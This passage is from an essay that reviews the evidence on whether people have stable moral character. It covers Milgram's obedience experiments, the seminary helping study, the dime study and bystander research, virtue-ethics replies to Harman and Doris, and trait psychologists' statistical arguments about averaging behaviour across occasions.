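This is weaker evidence against traits than it may seem. With 40 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. The researchers also didn't measure how kind or considerate the students were, and a person's reasons for being religious are at best a rough guide to that.

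Among the 16 students who helped, religion seemed to affect how they did it. Those who scored high on quest gave more tentative help (quest had a correlation of −0.53 with the helping score). The correlation came mostly from the students who scored 5 for helping, who tended to hold more orthodox religious beliefs and to score low on quest. They would not take the victim's word that he was all right. Some had a plan, such as taking him for coffee or telling him about the strength to be found in Christ, and kept to it while he grew increasingly anxious that the next student would arrive.

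Darley and Batson first called this kind of help rigid, then decided that "different" was fairer. They suggest that a person decides in an instant whether to stop, so the situation controls that choice, whereas how to help takes more thought, so personality can influence it more. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. The correlation, based on 16 people, only just reaches significance, and they had tried many others, so the idea, though attractive, needs a new test.

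### Why the hurried students walked on

When the researchers interviewed the students afterwards, almost all of them mentioned the man and said that, on reflection, he might have needed help. Many had apparently not realized this in the alley. They saw him, but in their hurry they did not see the situation as calling for a moral decision.

Others seem to have decided not to stop, and they arrived at the second building agitated and anxious. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying to help the experimenter, who was depending on them to arrive. They may have failed to stop because they were torn between two people who needed something from them, rather than because they were callous.

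Doris doubts that this obligation weighed much, because the students had just met the experimenter and earned only $2.50 for the whole study. But a promise to be on time can feel pressing even if it isn't important. The researchers also meant the man in the doorway to be ambiguous, and he may simply have looked drunk. A student who thought he was a drunk sleeping it off was not weighing punctuality against an emergency.

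The two explanations have different implications for whether the students' values were stable. A student who never recognised that the man might be ill never weighed punctuality against compassion, so his values could have been stable without influencing what he did. A student who recognised the need and walked on did make a choice, much as Milgram's distressed participants did. In principle, the helping scale separates these cases as 0 and 1, but Darley and Batson do not report how many students got each score. They also had to tell the cases apart partly from what students said later, when it was more comfortable to say they had not noticed.

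Like Milgram, Darley and Batson tested each person in only one condition. They found that 63% of students stopped when early and 10% when late. Those percentages could have come from a group in which one student in ten always stopped, about half stopped only when they had time, and the rest never did. They could also have come from a group in which every student had a 63% chance of stopping when early and a 10% chance when late. Doris concedes that studies like this one "can tell us nothing directly about the consistency of the subjects".

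### A dime in the phone booth

Alice Isen and Paula Levin published a more striking result in 1972. They left a dime in the coin-return slot of some public telephones in shopping centres and none in others. As each caller came out, a woman working for them dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 (88%) helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not (4%). Doris reports that some of the others walked over the papers.

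If these figures were reliable, they would be stronger evidence about individuals than the seminary study's results. Chance determined who found a dime, so it is very unlikely that the compassionate callers found one and the callous callers didn't. At least 84% of callers would therefore have to be people who help if they find a dime and don't otherwise, which leaves little room for lasting differences in helpfulness, at least with dropped papers.

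But the result has not held up well, and even the early evidence was mixed. In *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* (1975), Levin and Isen reported that people who found a dime were also more likely to post a letter that somebody seemed to have lost. *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975) also reported that a lucky event made people more helpful. But when James Weyant and Russell Clark tried to repeat the letter finding in *Dimes and Helping* (1976), they found no such difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes problems replicating the original study.

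The 4% is also suspiciously low. Macmillan's *Altruism*, a textbook chapter, describes a study in which researchers dropped coins or pencils during 1,497 lift rides. When only one other passenger was present, that person helped 40% of the time, without having found a dime first. A lift is smaller than a shopping centre and harder to walk away from, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, chance could easily produce a group of 25 in which almost nobody helps, and that would make the effect of the dime look far bigger than it is.

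A cheerful mood probably does make people somewhat more helpful. The Macmillan chapter calls this one of the most consistent findings in psychology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia refers to many other studies with a similar pattern. This claim is much less alarming, because few people believe that a generous person is equally generous in every mood. A modest effect of mood is also compatible with some people being more generous than others in good moods and bad.

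### The woman behind the curtain

Other experiments varied who else was present. Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin (1969) invited students at Columbia University to take part in what they called market research. A young woman gave each student some questionnaires and went behind a curtain that divided the room. A few minutes later, the students heard a loud crash and then her cries of pain. The sounds came from a tape, but fewer than 5% of the students suspected this.

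Of the students waiting alone, 70% offered help, compared with 7% of those sitting beside a stranger who had instructions not to react. Latané and Rodin also tested pairs of ordinary students who did not know each other. If each student had independently had a 70% chance of helping, at least one would have helped in 91% of pairs (1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91). Someone helped in 40% of pairs, the rate one would expect if being in company had cut each student's independent chance of helping to about 23%.

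The students who stayed in their seats mostly said they had not been sure what had happened, or had decided it was not serious. According to Doris, they did not feel they had been callous, and typically said they would readily help in a real emergency. Their explanation fits the experiment, even if it sounds like an excuse. A calm neighbour is evidence that nothing much is wrong, but here the researchers had planted that evidence, and it was false. As with the seminarians who did not take in the man's condition, the situation seems to have affected the students partly by changing what they believed.

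Latané and Darley found a different pattern when bystanders could not see each other. Students sat in separate cubicles and talked over an intercom. One of the voices was a recording of a person who seemed to have a seizure. Everyone who thought they were the only listener tried to help, compared with 62% of those who thought four other people could also hear. Those who did nothing were visibly upset when the experimenter came in. They could not see anyone else staying calm, but they could assume that someone else was helping.

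Both experiments are good evidence that the presence of others changes what people do, but they are much less informative about which people act. Latané and Darley gave personality tests in the seizure study, and measures such as authoritarianism and social responsibility did not predict helping, although students from smaller communities helped somewhat more. In other studies, Shalom Schwartz, who later devised the circle of values, found that people who tend to accept responsibility were more likely to help in emergencies. Doris considers these results modest and notes that other researchers have not always reproduced them. None of this work tested the same person both alone and with others present.

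### Fights on camera

Research on bystanders grew partly out of the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and the story that 38 witnesses did nothing to save her. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* challenges that story but treats it separately from the experiments, whose results do not depend on what her neighbours did. One can still ask whether people are as passive in a real emergency as they were in the laboratory.

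Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) looked at security-camera recordings of 219 aggressive incidents in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened.

These figures are good news for someone under attack, but they are consistent with the laboratory results. Only about a quarter of the bystanders (four out of 16) stepped in. A crowd can make each person less likely to help while making it more likely that somebody will. In the lift study, each passenger's rate of helping fell from 40% when alone to 20% with five others present. But if six passengers each have an independent 20% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is about 74%, compared with 40% for a passenger alone.

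A high rate of intervention does not refute situationism either. Doris claims that helping depends heavily on the situation, and he mentions staged emergencies in which nearly everyone helped. The recordings do count against the idea that people in public generally stand by. But a fight is louder than a man coughing in a doorway and much harder to mistake for something harmless, and it may be dangerous to step in. The recordings also do not follow anyone from one incident to the next, so someone who pulled two strangers apart might still have walked past the man in the alley at Princeton.

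## The philosophical argument that most people lack robust character

Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the experiments on obedience and helping to attack an idea of moral character that goes back to Aristotle. He thought of a virtue, such as courage or honesty, as a lasting state of character that shapes what a person notices, feels and does. In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe urged other philosophers to stop arguing about duty and obligation and return to ideas like Aristotle's. Many did, and virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person is like rather than from rules or consequences, became one of the main schools of moral philosophy. Virtue ethicists generally expect a good person to act well even when it is hard. In the late 1990s Harman and Doris replied that few people seem to be like that. In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) wrote that, put crudely, "people typically lack character".

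### The argument in steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides their argument into two stages. The first, as the philosopher Christian Miller reconstructs it, runs roughly like this:

1. If most people had virtues or vices as global traits, suitable experiments would find most people behaving accordingly.
2. Suitable experiments do not find this.
3. So most people do not have virtues or vices as global traits.

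Harman and Doris then apply the result to ethics:

4. Virtue ethics in Aristotle's tradition assumes that such traits are common and help to explain what people do.
5. So that tradition relies on a mistaken psychology.

A global trait appears across widely different situations. Harman and Doris concentrate on compassion because psychologists have studied helping so much, but they expect their conclusions to hold for the other virtues too.

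In *Character and Consistency*, an early chapter of his book, Doris says that someone who has a trait will act in the relevant way, when circumstances call for it, with a probability "markedly above chance". He gives no figure, partly because people may expect more reliability from loyalty than from compassion. He also thinks behaviour is better evidence of a trait when the situation discourages it enough that people differ in how they act. Chatting at a party where everyone is chatting, for example, is poor evidence that someone is outgoing.

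Doris accepts that people behave in much the same way when a similar situation recurs, which he calls stability, but denies that they behave consistently across widely different situations. He also denies that good qualities usually come together, for example that an honest person is probably brave and loyal too. In his view, a typical personality is a collection of local traits, some admirable and some not, each confined to a narrow kind of situation.

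Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, imagines a man called Romo who would save a stranger from an oncoming train, a charging bull or a murderer with a knife, but only when he was in a good mood. If Romo would do this every time he was in a good mood, he has the local trait of courage-in-a-good-mood. He is not brave in the global sense, because a stranger on the tracks needs help just as badly when Romo is in a bad mood.

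Alfano thinks Doris would even separate courage under rifle fire from courage under artillery fire. A review of Doris's *Lack of Character* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that he never specifies how narrow a local trait should be. This is a real gap, since anyone's behaviour will look consistent if we divide situations finely enough.

### From group results to individual character

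The experiments on obedience and helping put each person in only one condition, but Harman and Doris can still reach their third step because it requires only an upper limit on how many people are reliably good. Suppose the groups differed only by chance. If 10% of the late seminary students stopped for the man in the alley, then at most about 10% of all the students would have stopped both when late and when early. When someone else pressed the switches in Milgram's laboratory, only three of 40 participants refused to continue to the end, so at most about 7.5% of such people would have refused in every version.

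The same reasoning sets an upper limit on how many participants were thoroughly cruel or servile. Only four of 40 went on to the last switch after two fellow teachers rebelled, so no more than about 10% would have gone to the end whatever their companions did. These limits are rough because the groups were small, but most participants clearly fell between the two extremes.

These limits concern how many people meet a standard, not how people rank. In case A of the earlier example, Ana gave the most coins both when calm and under pressure, but she would fail a test that required eight coins each time. Evidence that people keep the same rank can therefore support the existence of traits without showing that many people are virtuous.

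A single failure is stronger evidence against some virtues than others. Alfano compares honesty and fidelity to a coin that is supposed to land heads every time. One tail disproves that claim, while one head is only weak evidence for it. A man who resists 80% of his opportunities to cheat on his wife is not faithful. Generosity requires less consistency, so missing one chance to help is weak evidence that a person lacks it. Gopal Sreenivasan, a defender of virtue ethics, goes further and argues that one-off experiments cannot establish that anybody lacks a trait.

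Sreenivasan is right about an individual act of helping, but a group result is more informative. If all ten late seminarians had been people who help 60% of the time even when late, the chance that at most one would help would have been about 0.2%. At 30%, it would have been about 15%. The result is hard to reconcile with dependable compassion in most of the group, but compatible with a weaker kind.

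### What Harman and Doris do not claim

Critics often accuse Harman and Doris of denying that character traits exist. Harman encouraged this in 1999 by writing that "it may even be the case that there is no such thing as character". In *Skepticism about Character Traits*, Harman (2009) wrote that social psychology does not show that there are no such traits, but only undermines people's confidence that they obviously exist. Doris has repeatedly said that traits exist, and the local traits he describes are lasting differences between people. He also allows that a few people may be truly virtuous and a few truly vicious, and he says he knows of no situationist who thinks that individual differences hardly matter.

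According to Upton's *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology* (2009), Harman wants people to stop talking about character and work on changing situations, whereas Doris wants to replace, or at least supplement, global traits with local ones.

Harman argues in part that people who see someone act tend to attribute the action to character and overlook the circumstances, a habit psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. If so, our impression that a friend is honest is weak evidence that she is. Harman compares trust in such impressions to a psychotherapist's faith, based only on personal experience, that a method works. Doris adds that most people encounter a fairly regular range of situations, so a friend may look consistent because her circumstances seldom change.

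There are good replies to both points. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that the error found in experiments is widespread in everyday judgements of people. Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, notes that people partly choose their circumstances. He contrasts his own habit of paying his bills on time with a neighbour who sinks into debt by spending lavishly on mistresses. The two might behave more alike in the same position, but character helps to explain why only the neighbour is in debt.

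Character affects which situations people choose to enter. Experiments that assign people to situations remove this influence, so they probably understate how much character matters in ordinary life. But people don't always know what a situation will involve when they choose it. Milgram's volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of memory and were then told to give another person what appeared to be electric shocks.

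### Why it matters that the influences are small

Doris finds slight influences more unsettling than extreme ones, and Alfano adds that the slight ones are not even temptations. A temptation, such as money in an unguarded till, is a reason to do what one ought not to do. Finding a coin in a phone booth is no reason to help a stranger or to ignore her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) points out that it would be odd to justify walking past her by saying that one had failed to find a dime.

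A compassionate person's behaviour should depend on things like how badly someone is hurt, and not much on anything else. Harman and Doris think the experiments show people failing in both ways. The callers in the shopping centres seemed to respond to finding a coin, which was irrelevant, while Milgram's participants responded too little to a man's screams. If a person sincerely values the welfare of others but helps only when they have time, their schedule affects who gets help more than need does.

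The evidence for situationism is weakest for the most trivial influences. Studies found that people helped more after finding a dime and less when in a hurry, but both results are shaky. Milgram's obedience results are more secure, but an insistent scientist in the same room is not a trivial influence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to doubts about particular studies by pointing to the trend across many of them, and Doris likewise says that his case does not depend on one or two experiments. This is a fair defence of the claim that behaviour varies a great deal with circumstances. It is a much weaker defence of the more alarming claim that trivial circumstances regularly determine whether people behave decently, because that claim needs studies of trivial circumstances whose results hold up.

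### Did another value win?

Upton reports that almost all of Harman's and Doris's critics accuse them of attacking a crude version of virtue. One version of this complaint is that a person who fails to help may be acting on some other value. Robert Solomon suggested that Milgram's participants were showing obedience and that the hurried seminarians were showing punctuality. Rachana Kamtekar proposed that Milgram's participants were both compassionate and obedient, and that their obedience outweighed their compassion.

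*No Character or Personality* (Harman 2003) rejects Solomon's explanation, and Alfano argues against Kamtekar's explanation using Milgram's variations on his experiment. Obedience fell when the learner was placed closer to the participant, even though shocking a man through a wall is no kinder than shocking him at arm's length. Someone who put obedience above compassion in one version should, it seems, have done so in the others.

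This does not rule out a conflict of values. If participants cared about both obedience and compassion, bringing the learner closer may have strengthened their compassion enough to change what they did. But then the value they acted on depended on where the learner sat. So the reply makes it believable that most participants had decent values, but not that those values reliably guided them.

### Whose reading of the situation counts?

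Kamtekar mainly objects that Harman and Doris misunderstand what a virtue is. She argues that, on the traditional view, a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately in judgement, feeling and action, and that it requires practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. A wise person is sometimes frank and sometimes discreet, and fights on some occasions but runs away on others. An observer who only counted acts would call this inconsistent, but the pattern may make sense to the person herself, given her values and plans.

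Sreenivasan's *Errors about errors* (2002) makes a related demand on experimenters. On Montmarquet's account of it, a fair test of honesty must use a situation that the participant also sees as calling for honesty. The situation must also be central to the virtue, and Sreenivasan doubts that a chance to pocket stray change is. Finally, the participant must have no overriding reason to act otherwise. Some virtue ethicists have adopted a psychological model of if–then patterns to describe how a person's own reading of a situation leads to behaviour.

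Montmarquet objects that noticing when help is needed is part of being compassionate. On his view, a student who passes a man slumped in a doorway and does not see that he may need help is not excused by having misread the scene, because the misreading is itself the failure. Otherwise a sufficiently inattentive person would count as perfectly compassionate. Harman replies to Kamtekar that he wants to know whether social psychologists' results cast doubt on what ordinary people, or particular virtue ethicists, believe about character, and that how the psychologists define it does not much matter.

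People may also be poor judges of their own reasons. Julia Annas, another virtue ethicist, would start from a person's own account of her actions, and Alfano replies that people often invent such accounts afterwards. He cites Jonathan Haidt's studies of a story in which a brother and sister have sex once, use a condom, keep it secret and never regret it. Most participants condemned them and mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, which the story had ruled out. When the experimenters pointed this out, participants typically kept their verdict and said they just knew it was wrong. This is good evidence against trusting people's explanations of their judgements, but hardly evidence that their values are unstable, because they kept the same judgement even when none of their reasons held.

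Kamtekar's reply allows for people whose values stay the same while their behaviour varies, such as the seminarians who did not realise that the man might be ill. But almost any behaviour is consistent with some outlook, so the reply is weak unless someone can first establish a person's outlook and then use it to predict their behaviour.

### Fear of embarrassment

In 2005 the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver proposed that a single motive, fear of embarrassment, lies behind many of the classic results. On their account, people in these experiments are confused about what is going on, and they are inhibited by the embarrassment they would risk if they defied a scientist in his own laboratory or burst in on a stranger who might turn out to be fine. Sabini and Silver add that people do not realise how powerful this fear is, which would help to explain why the results surprise us.

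If they are right that people were avoiding embarrassment, the influences were less trivial than they looked. Avoiding embarrassment is a motive for doing the wrong thing, so it is a temptation in Alfano's sense, and everyone already knew that people give in to temptation. The explanation fits Milgram's participants and the students who heard a woman cry out behind a curtain, but not the dime experiment, since failing to find a coin embarrasses nobody. The late seminarians had no audience in the alley except the sick man, although they may have dreaded being embarrassed when they arrived late.

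Sabini and Silver also object that whether someone picks up a stranger's papers is not an important sign of character. Alfano replies with research on a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Players behaved much the same whether the sum was $10 or $100, and in another study a 25-fold rise in the stakes changed behaviour only slightly. This is some evidence that small choices resemble large ones when both are about sharing money, but it gives little basis for predicting who would help a casualty.

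Situationists can accept most of what Sabini and Silver say. The two psychologists agree that morally unimportant features of a situation affect what people do. A readiness to let someone suffer rather than make a scene is not a virtue, and if nearly everyone has this readiness to the same degree, it is not a trait either. However, their account does support the belief that the participants cared about the victim but lost their nerve.

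### Mixed traits

Christian Miller (not the Miller who commented on Burger's replication) agrees with Harman and Doris that most people lack the virtues. But he thinks most people have global traits that are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. He calls these traits mixed because each combines morally good dispositions with bad ones. A mixed trait of helping might include real concern for people in need and a strong wish not to look foolish. Someone with this trait would help in some situations and not in others, even though their character had not changed.

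Doris could describe the same person as having several local traits, and the experiments on helping cannot show which description is better. If Miller is right, a researcher who learned how strongly someone's concern competes with their fear of looking foolish could predict what that person would do in a quite different situation. If the person has only a bundle of unconnected local traits, the researcher would have to study them again in each new setting. Testing this would require following the same people through many situations.

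A bleaker possibility is that most people have vices. Harman and Doris think the evidence counts against this too, although Bates and Kleingeld (2018) disagree. Cruelty, at least, seems unlikely to be widespread, because Milgram's participants rarely chose the highest shock when they could set the level themselves.

Of the replies so far, Miller's is the most promising for someone who believes that ordinary people have a lasting moral character. But the character he describes is a stable mixture of motives, including those that lead people to stand by when others need help. A person could keep such a character all their life, and be predictable to anyone who knew them well enough, yet still not be dependable.

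### If virtue was always rare

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps the most common reply from Aristotle's defenders is that nobody ever expected most people to be virtuous. Michael DePaul says the experimental results are pretty much what Plato would have predicted. Aristotle wrote that the many "naturally obey fear, not shame", and avoid wrongdoing because of the penalties. If virtue takes a lifetime to acquire and few people succeed, it is no surprise that two thirds of a group of ordinary men obeyed Milgram's experimenter.

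Miller refines this reply with a distinction from Aristotle. Virtuous people do the right thing wholeheartedly, and continent people do it despite conflicting desires. Incontinent people want to do right but give in, while vicious people do wrong wholeheartedly. Many of Milgram's participants, who sweated and protested as they pressed the switches, seem to have been incontinent. Christine Swanton accordingly treats their distress as a sign that their virtue was incomplete rather than absent.

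Alfano calls the appeal to rarity "the dodge". Alasdair MacIntyre, one of the best-known modern virtue ethicists, claims that we could explain very little in human life without virtues and vices such as courage and cowardice. But if hardly anyone is virtuous, virtue can explain little of what people do. Virtue ethicists also recommend their approach as a guide to moral education, and Aristotle thought that anyone whose capacity for virtue was not "maimed" could acquire it by study and care. Virtue ethicists therefore need to explain how ordinary people can become virtuous.

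Some virtue ethicists answer that virtue is a skill that people acquire through long practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this view. There is no agreed measure of how well a person lives, as there is for how well a person plays chess, and it is unclear what practising at life would involve. Expertise also tends to be narrow. Experts in baseball trivia, for example, have unusually good memories for baseball but not for other subjects. If moral skill works the same way, practice may produce only the local traits that Doris describes, such as a nurse's patience with frightened patients but not with his own children.

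A person needs only minimal decency, not sainthood, to stop giving electric shocks to a man who is begging to be let out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about minimal decency with the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners. That study has been criticized so seriously that some people want it removed from textbooks. Milgram's experiments are better evidence for the same point, even allowing for participants who doubted that the shocks were real.

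The appeal to rarity succeeds as a defence of the ideal of virtue, because virtue ethics can be right about how people should try to live even if few people meet its standard. But the appeal does not defend ordinary people, since anyone who makes it concedes that most of us are not reliably good under pressure. The version based on incontinence fits the distress of Milgram's participants well. It allows that most people have the right values, but it still implies that people often fail to act on them.

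The claim that humans have stable values and language models don't is about people in general. Someone who defends it by explaining Milgram's results as a sign that true virtue is rare has switched from people in general to the virtuous few. A language model that abandons its standards when a user insists falls short of Aristotle's ideal, but by this defender's account so do most people.

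## The trait psychologists' reply: consistency in averages

Milgram, Darley and Batson tested each person only once, but other psychologists had been testing the same people repeatedly since the 1920s. At first the evidence from these repeated tests seemed to favour the situationists, because how a person acted once was a poor guide to how they acted another time. From the late 1970s, trait psychologists replied that people differ reliably in how they behave on average, and that researchers should look at those averages rather than at single acts.

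### Children who cheated

For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren many chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, they collected the children's answers, secretly copied them, and handed the papers back with an answer key so that the children could mark their own work. Any answer changed after the copying showed that the child had cheated. In another, the children had to put pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and anyone who did this too well had probably peeped. Other tests gave them a chance to exaggerate their athletic results or keep a coin they found in a puzzle box.

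The average correlation between two different kinds of test was about 0.23. A child who copied from the answer key was only a little more likely than others to peep or to keep the coin. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of habits tied to particular situations rather than one general trait. The children were much more predictable when the situation was the same. Copying from an answer key correlated at about 0.79 with copying from one again some six months later. Doris means this pattern when he says that people have local traits but few global ones.

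Forty years later, Walter Mischel made a similar complaint about traits in general. In *Personality and Assessment* he coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for "the correlation between .20 and .30 which is found persistently" when researchers use a questionnaire about almost any trait to predict almost any behaviour. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) reprints the passage. David Funder, a leading defender of traits who also wrote the W. W. Norton chapter on the debate, notes that Mischel's figure did not cover correlations between questionnaires, which are often much higher. In 1980 the psychologist Richard Nisbett raised the supposed limit to 0.40.

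To see how useful such a correlation is, suppose that half the members of a group cheat, and someone predicts that the cheaters will be the half with the lower honesty scores. If the scores were useless, the prediction would be right for 50% of people. With a correlation of 0.30 it would be right for 65%, and with 0.40 for 70%. W. W. Norton's chapter argues that 70% is good enough for many purposes, such as choosing employees for an expensive training course. It would be less reassuring to someone deciding whether to trust one particular employee with cash.

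### Epstein's daily records

Seymour Epstein, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, published the best-known reply in 1979. He thought researchers had found little consistency because they had measured too little behaviour. Psychologists often compared one act with one other act and treated the result as a test of whether character exists. This is like judging a student's knowledge of history from one exam question, which the student might get right or wrong by chance.

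Epstein had students keep daily records of their feelings, impulses and actions for several weeks. In one study he also collected data on things an observer could count, such as telephone calls and forgotten pencils. He then compared each student's odd-numbered days with their even-numbered days. When he compared just one odd day with one even day, the correlations were mostly below 0.30, much as Mischel would have predicted. They rose steadily as he averaged over more days, and many were above 0.80 when he averaged about two weeks' worth of each.

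Other researchers have found the same pattern. For *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (1984), Diener and Larsen gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. When the alarm sounded, the students recorded what they were doing and how they felt, which produced 3,512 reports. The table compares each student's average over the first three weeks with the average over the second three. It also gives Diener and Larsen's estimate of the correlation between two single occasions, adjusted for measurement error.

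| What students reported | Three-week averages | Two single occasions (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Pleasant feelings | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Being productive | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Being physically active | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Feeling sociable | 0.34 | 0.03 |

How active a student was one afternoon barely predicted how active they were on another, but students who were more active over three weeks tended to be more active over the next three. Reports of life satisfaction were consistent with almost no averaging, perhaps because people form a judgement about their lives and repeat it. How sociable students felt remained fairly unpredictable even after averaging.

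The correlations can be even higher over short periods. According to *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's weekly averages for experiences related to neuroticism, extraversion and openness correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 from one week to the next. These figures, like most of Diener and Larsen's, come from self-reports, so part of the stability may come from how people like to describe themselves. This concern applies less to Epstein's data on telephone calls and forgotten pencils.

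### Why averaging works, and where it stops

The gain from averaging follows from a short calculation. Suppose the score for each act is the sum of the person's lasting tendency and everything else that influenced the act on that occasion, such as mood, tiredness or who was watching. Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Scale the scores so that single acts have a variance of 1, and let r be the part due to differences between people's tendencies. The remaining 1 − r comes from the occasion. Two acts by the same person have only the tendency in common, so the correlation between them is r.

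Now take the average of k acts by each person. The tendency is the same in every act, so its variance is still r. The influences of the moment are sometimes favourable and sometimes not, and if they are independent of each other, averaging cuts their variance to (1 − r)/k. The correlation between two such averages is the variance they have in common divided by the total:

r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

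This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. It gives the reliability of the average, which is how closely that average would agree with the average of k new acts by the same people. With Hartshorne and May's figure of r = 0.23, nine acts give a reliability of 2.07/2.84, or 0.73, and thirty acts give 0.90. A psychologist who gave each child thirty different honesty tests could therefore rank the children in much the same order as a colleague who used thirty others.

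Predicting one new act is much harder. The average and the new act again have only the tendency in common, but the new act comes with all the influences of its own moment, and no amount of earlier observation removes them. The correlation between an average of k acts and one new act is

r / √[r + (1 − r)/k]

As k grows, (1 − r)/k shrinks towards zero and the correlation approaches r/√r = √r. For r = 0.23, the limit is 0.48.

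| Acts in each average | Correlation between two averages | Correlation between an average and one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Even someone who had watched a child for years and knew her average honesty perfectly could predict her honesty on the next test with a correlation of only 0.48. In the example where half the group cheats, the prediction would be right about 74% of the time. Going from one observed act to nine raises the correlation with a new act from 0.23 to 0.41, and all further observations add only 0.07.

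Mischel's 0.30 and Epstein's 0.80 can therefore both be true of the same people. Epstein showed that people differ in lasting ways that single acts largely hide, but not that single acts are more predictable than Mischel thought. Diener and Larsen say this explicitly about both his results and their own. But if r were exactly zero, even the average of a million acts would predict nothing, so the success of averaging counts against the claim that traits are an illusion.

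The value of r depends on what researchers measure. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* gives recent figures from studies in which people rated how outgoing, agreeable and so on they were at particular moments. Differences between people accounted for 48% to 58% of the variance in these ratings. This corresponds to an r of about 0.5, which means that predictions of a new rating could correlate with it at no more than about 0.7. That r is much higher than the one for the honesty tests. But self-ratings may overstate consistency, because someone who thinks of herself as friendly may rate herself as friendly on most occasions, whereas Hartshorne and May's children did not know that anyone was measuring their honesty.

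Even in self-reports, people vary a great deal around their own averages. William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher combined studies in which people repeatedly rated their recent behaviour. According to *How Stable, Really?*, they found that trait questionnaires predicted people's average behaviour well, but each person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from one another. A typical introvert was quite often as talkative as a typical extravert, though the extravert was talkative more often.

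### Are the effects of situations any larger?

Situationists had inferred from the low correlations for traits that situations must matter more. In 1983 Funder and his colleague Daniel Ozer checked this by going back to some classic experiments and converting their results into correlations. They obtained these values, which W. W. Norton's chapter reprints:

| Feature of the situation | What it affected | Size of correlation |
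|---|---|---|
| Distance of the learner in Milgram's laboratory | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Hurry in the seminary study | Helping | 0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | 0.38 |
| Closeness of Milgram's experimenter | Obedience | 0.36 |
| Payment for telling someone that a dull task was fun | Change of opinion about the task | 0.36 |

So some of the most famous experiments on the power of situations found effects about as strong as the "personality coefficient" that was supposed to show that traits are weak, and stronger than most situational effects. In a later review of social psychology, the average effect of a situation was 0.21, with about two thirds of experiments between 0.06 and 0.36.

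Milgram's own counts illustrate the conversion. When the experimenter was in the room and participants could hear the learner protest, 62.5% obeyed to the end; when he gave his orders by telephone, 22.5% did. For two groups of the same size, the correlation between the condition and a yes-or-no act is half the difference between the two proportions, divided by √[p(1 − p)], where p is the proportion in both groups together. Here that is 0.20/0.494, or about 0.40. The most persuasive part of Funder and Ozer's argument is that anyone impressed by a fall of 40 percentage points, which most people would call enormous, should not dismiss the equivalent correlation.

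However, the two kinds of correlation are not directly comparable, because an experimenter chooses how different the situations are, and the more different they are, the larger the correlation. The same formula gives a correlation of 0.83 when the version in which someone else pressed the switches (37 of 40 participants went on to the end) is compared with the version in which two fellow teachers rebelled (4 of 40). Funder and Ozer's 0.42 and 0.36 therefore apply to the particular contrasts they used and are weak evidence about situations in general.

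Correlations for traits also depend on researchers' choices. A researcher who compared only the most and least honest tenths of children would get a larger correlation than one who tested everybody. Diener and Larsen add that a correlation may be large just because the researcher averaged over more occasions. They consider ratings by friends especially awkward because these draw on an unknown number of past observations.

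Traits and situations also do not compete for a fixed amount of influence. In case A of the coin example, Ana, Ben and Cleo kept their order perfectly, yet pressure correlated at −0.68 with the number of coins they gave, a very strong effect of the situation.

Funder also reports an argument that when behaviour has several causes, a correlation of 0.30 or 0.40 is about as much as one could expect from any one of them. If six independent causes contributed equally to an act and together determined it completely, each would correlate with it at 1/√6, or about 0.41. With ten causes, it would be about 0.32. This is a good reason not to expect correlations of 0.80 from a questionnaire, but it applies equally to any single feature of a situation, so it cannot settle whether traits or situations matter more.

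Funder and Ozer's comparison refutes the claim that psychologists had measured the effects of traits and situations and found situations far stronger. It does not weaken the situationists' better argument, that changing the circumstances can change what most people do. Even if a trait had correlated with obedience at 0.40 in Milgram's experiment, the experimenter could still have got nearly two thirds of the participants to press the last switch.

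### Keeping one's place over the years

Epstein's students kept their records for only a few weeks, but a trait is supposed to last much longer. Most long-term research uses questionnaires about the Big Five, the broad traits many psychologists use to group differences in personality. They are neuroticism (a tendency to worry and be upset), extraversion, openness to new experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness (being orderly and self-disciplined). Psychologists usually measure the rank-order stability of these traits.

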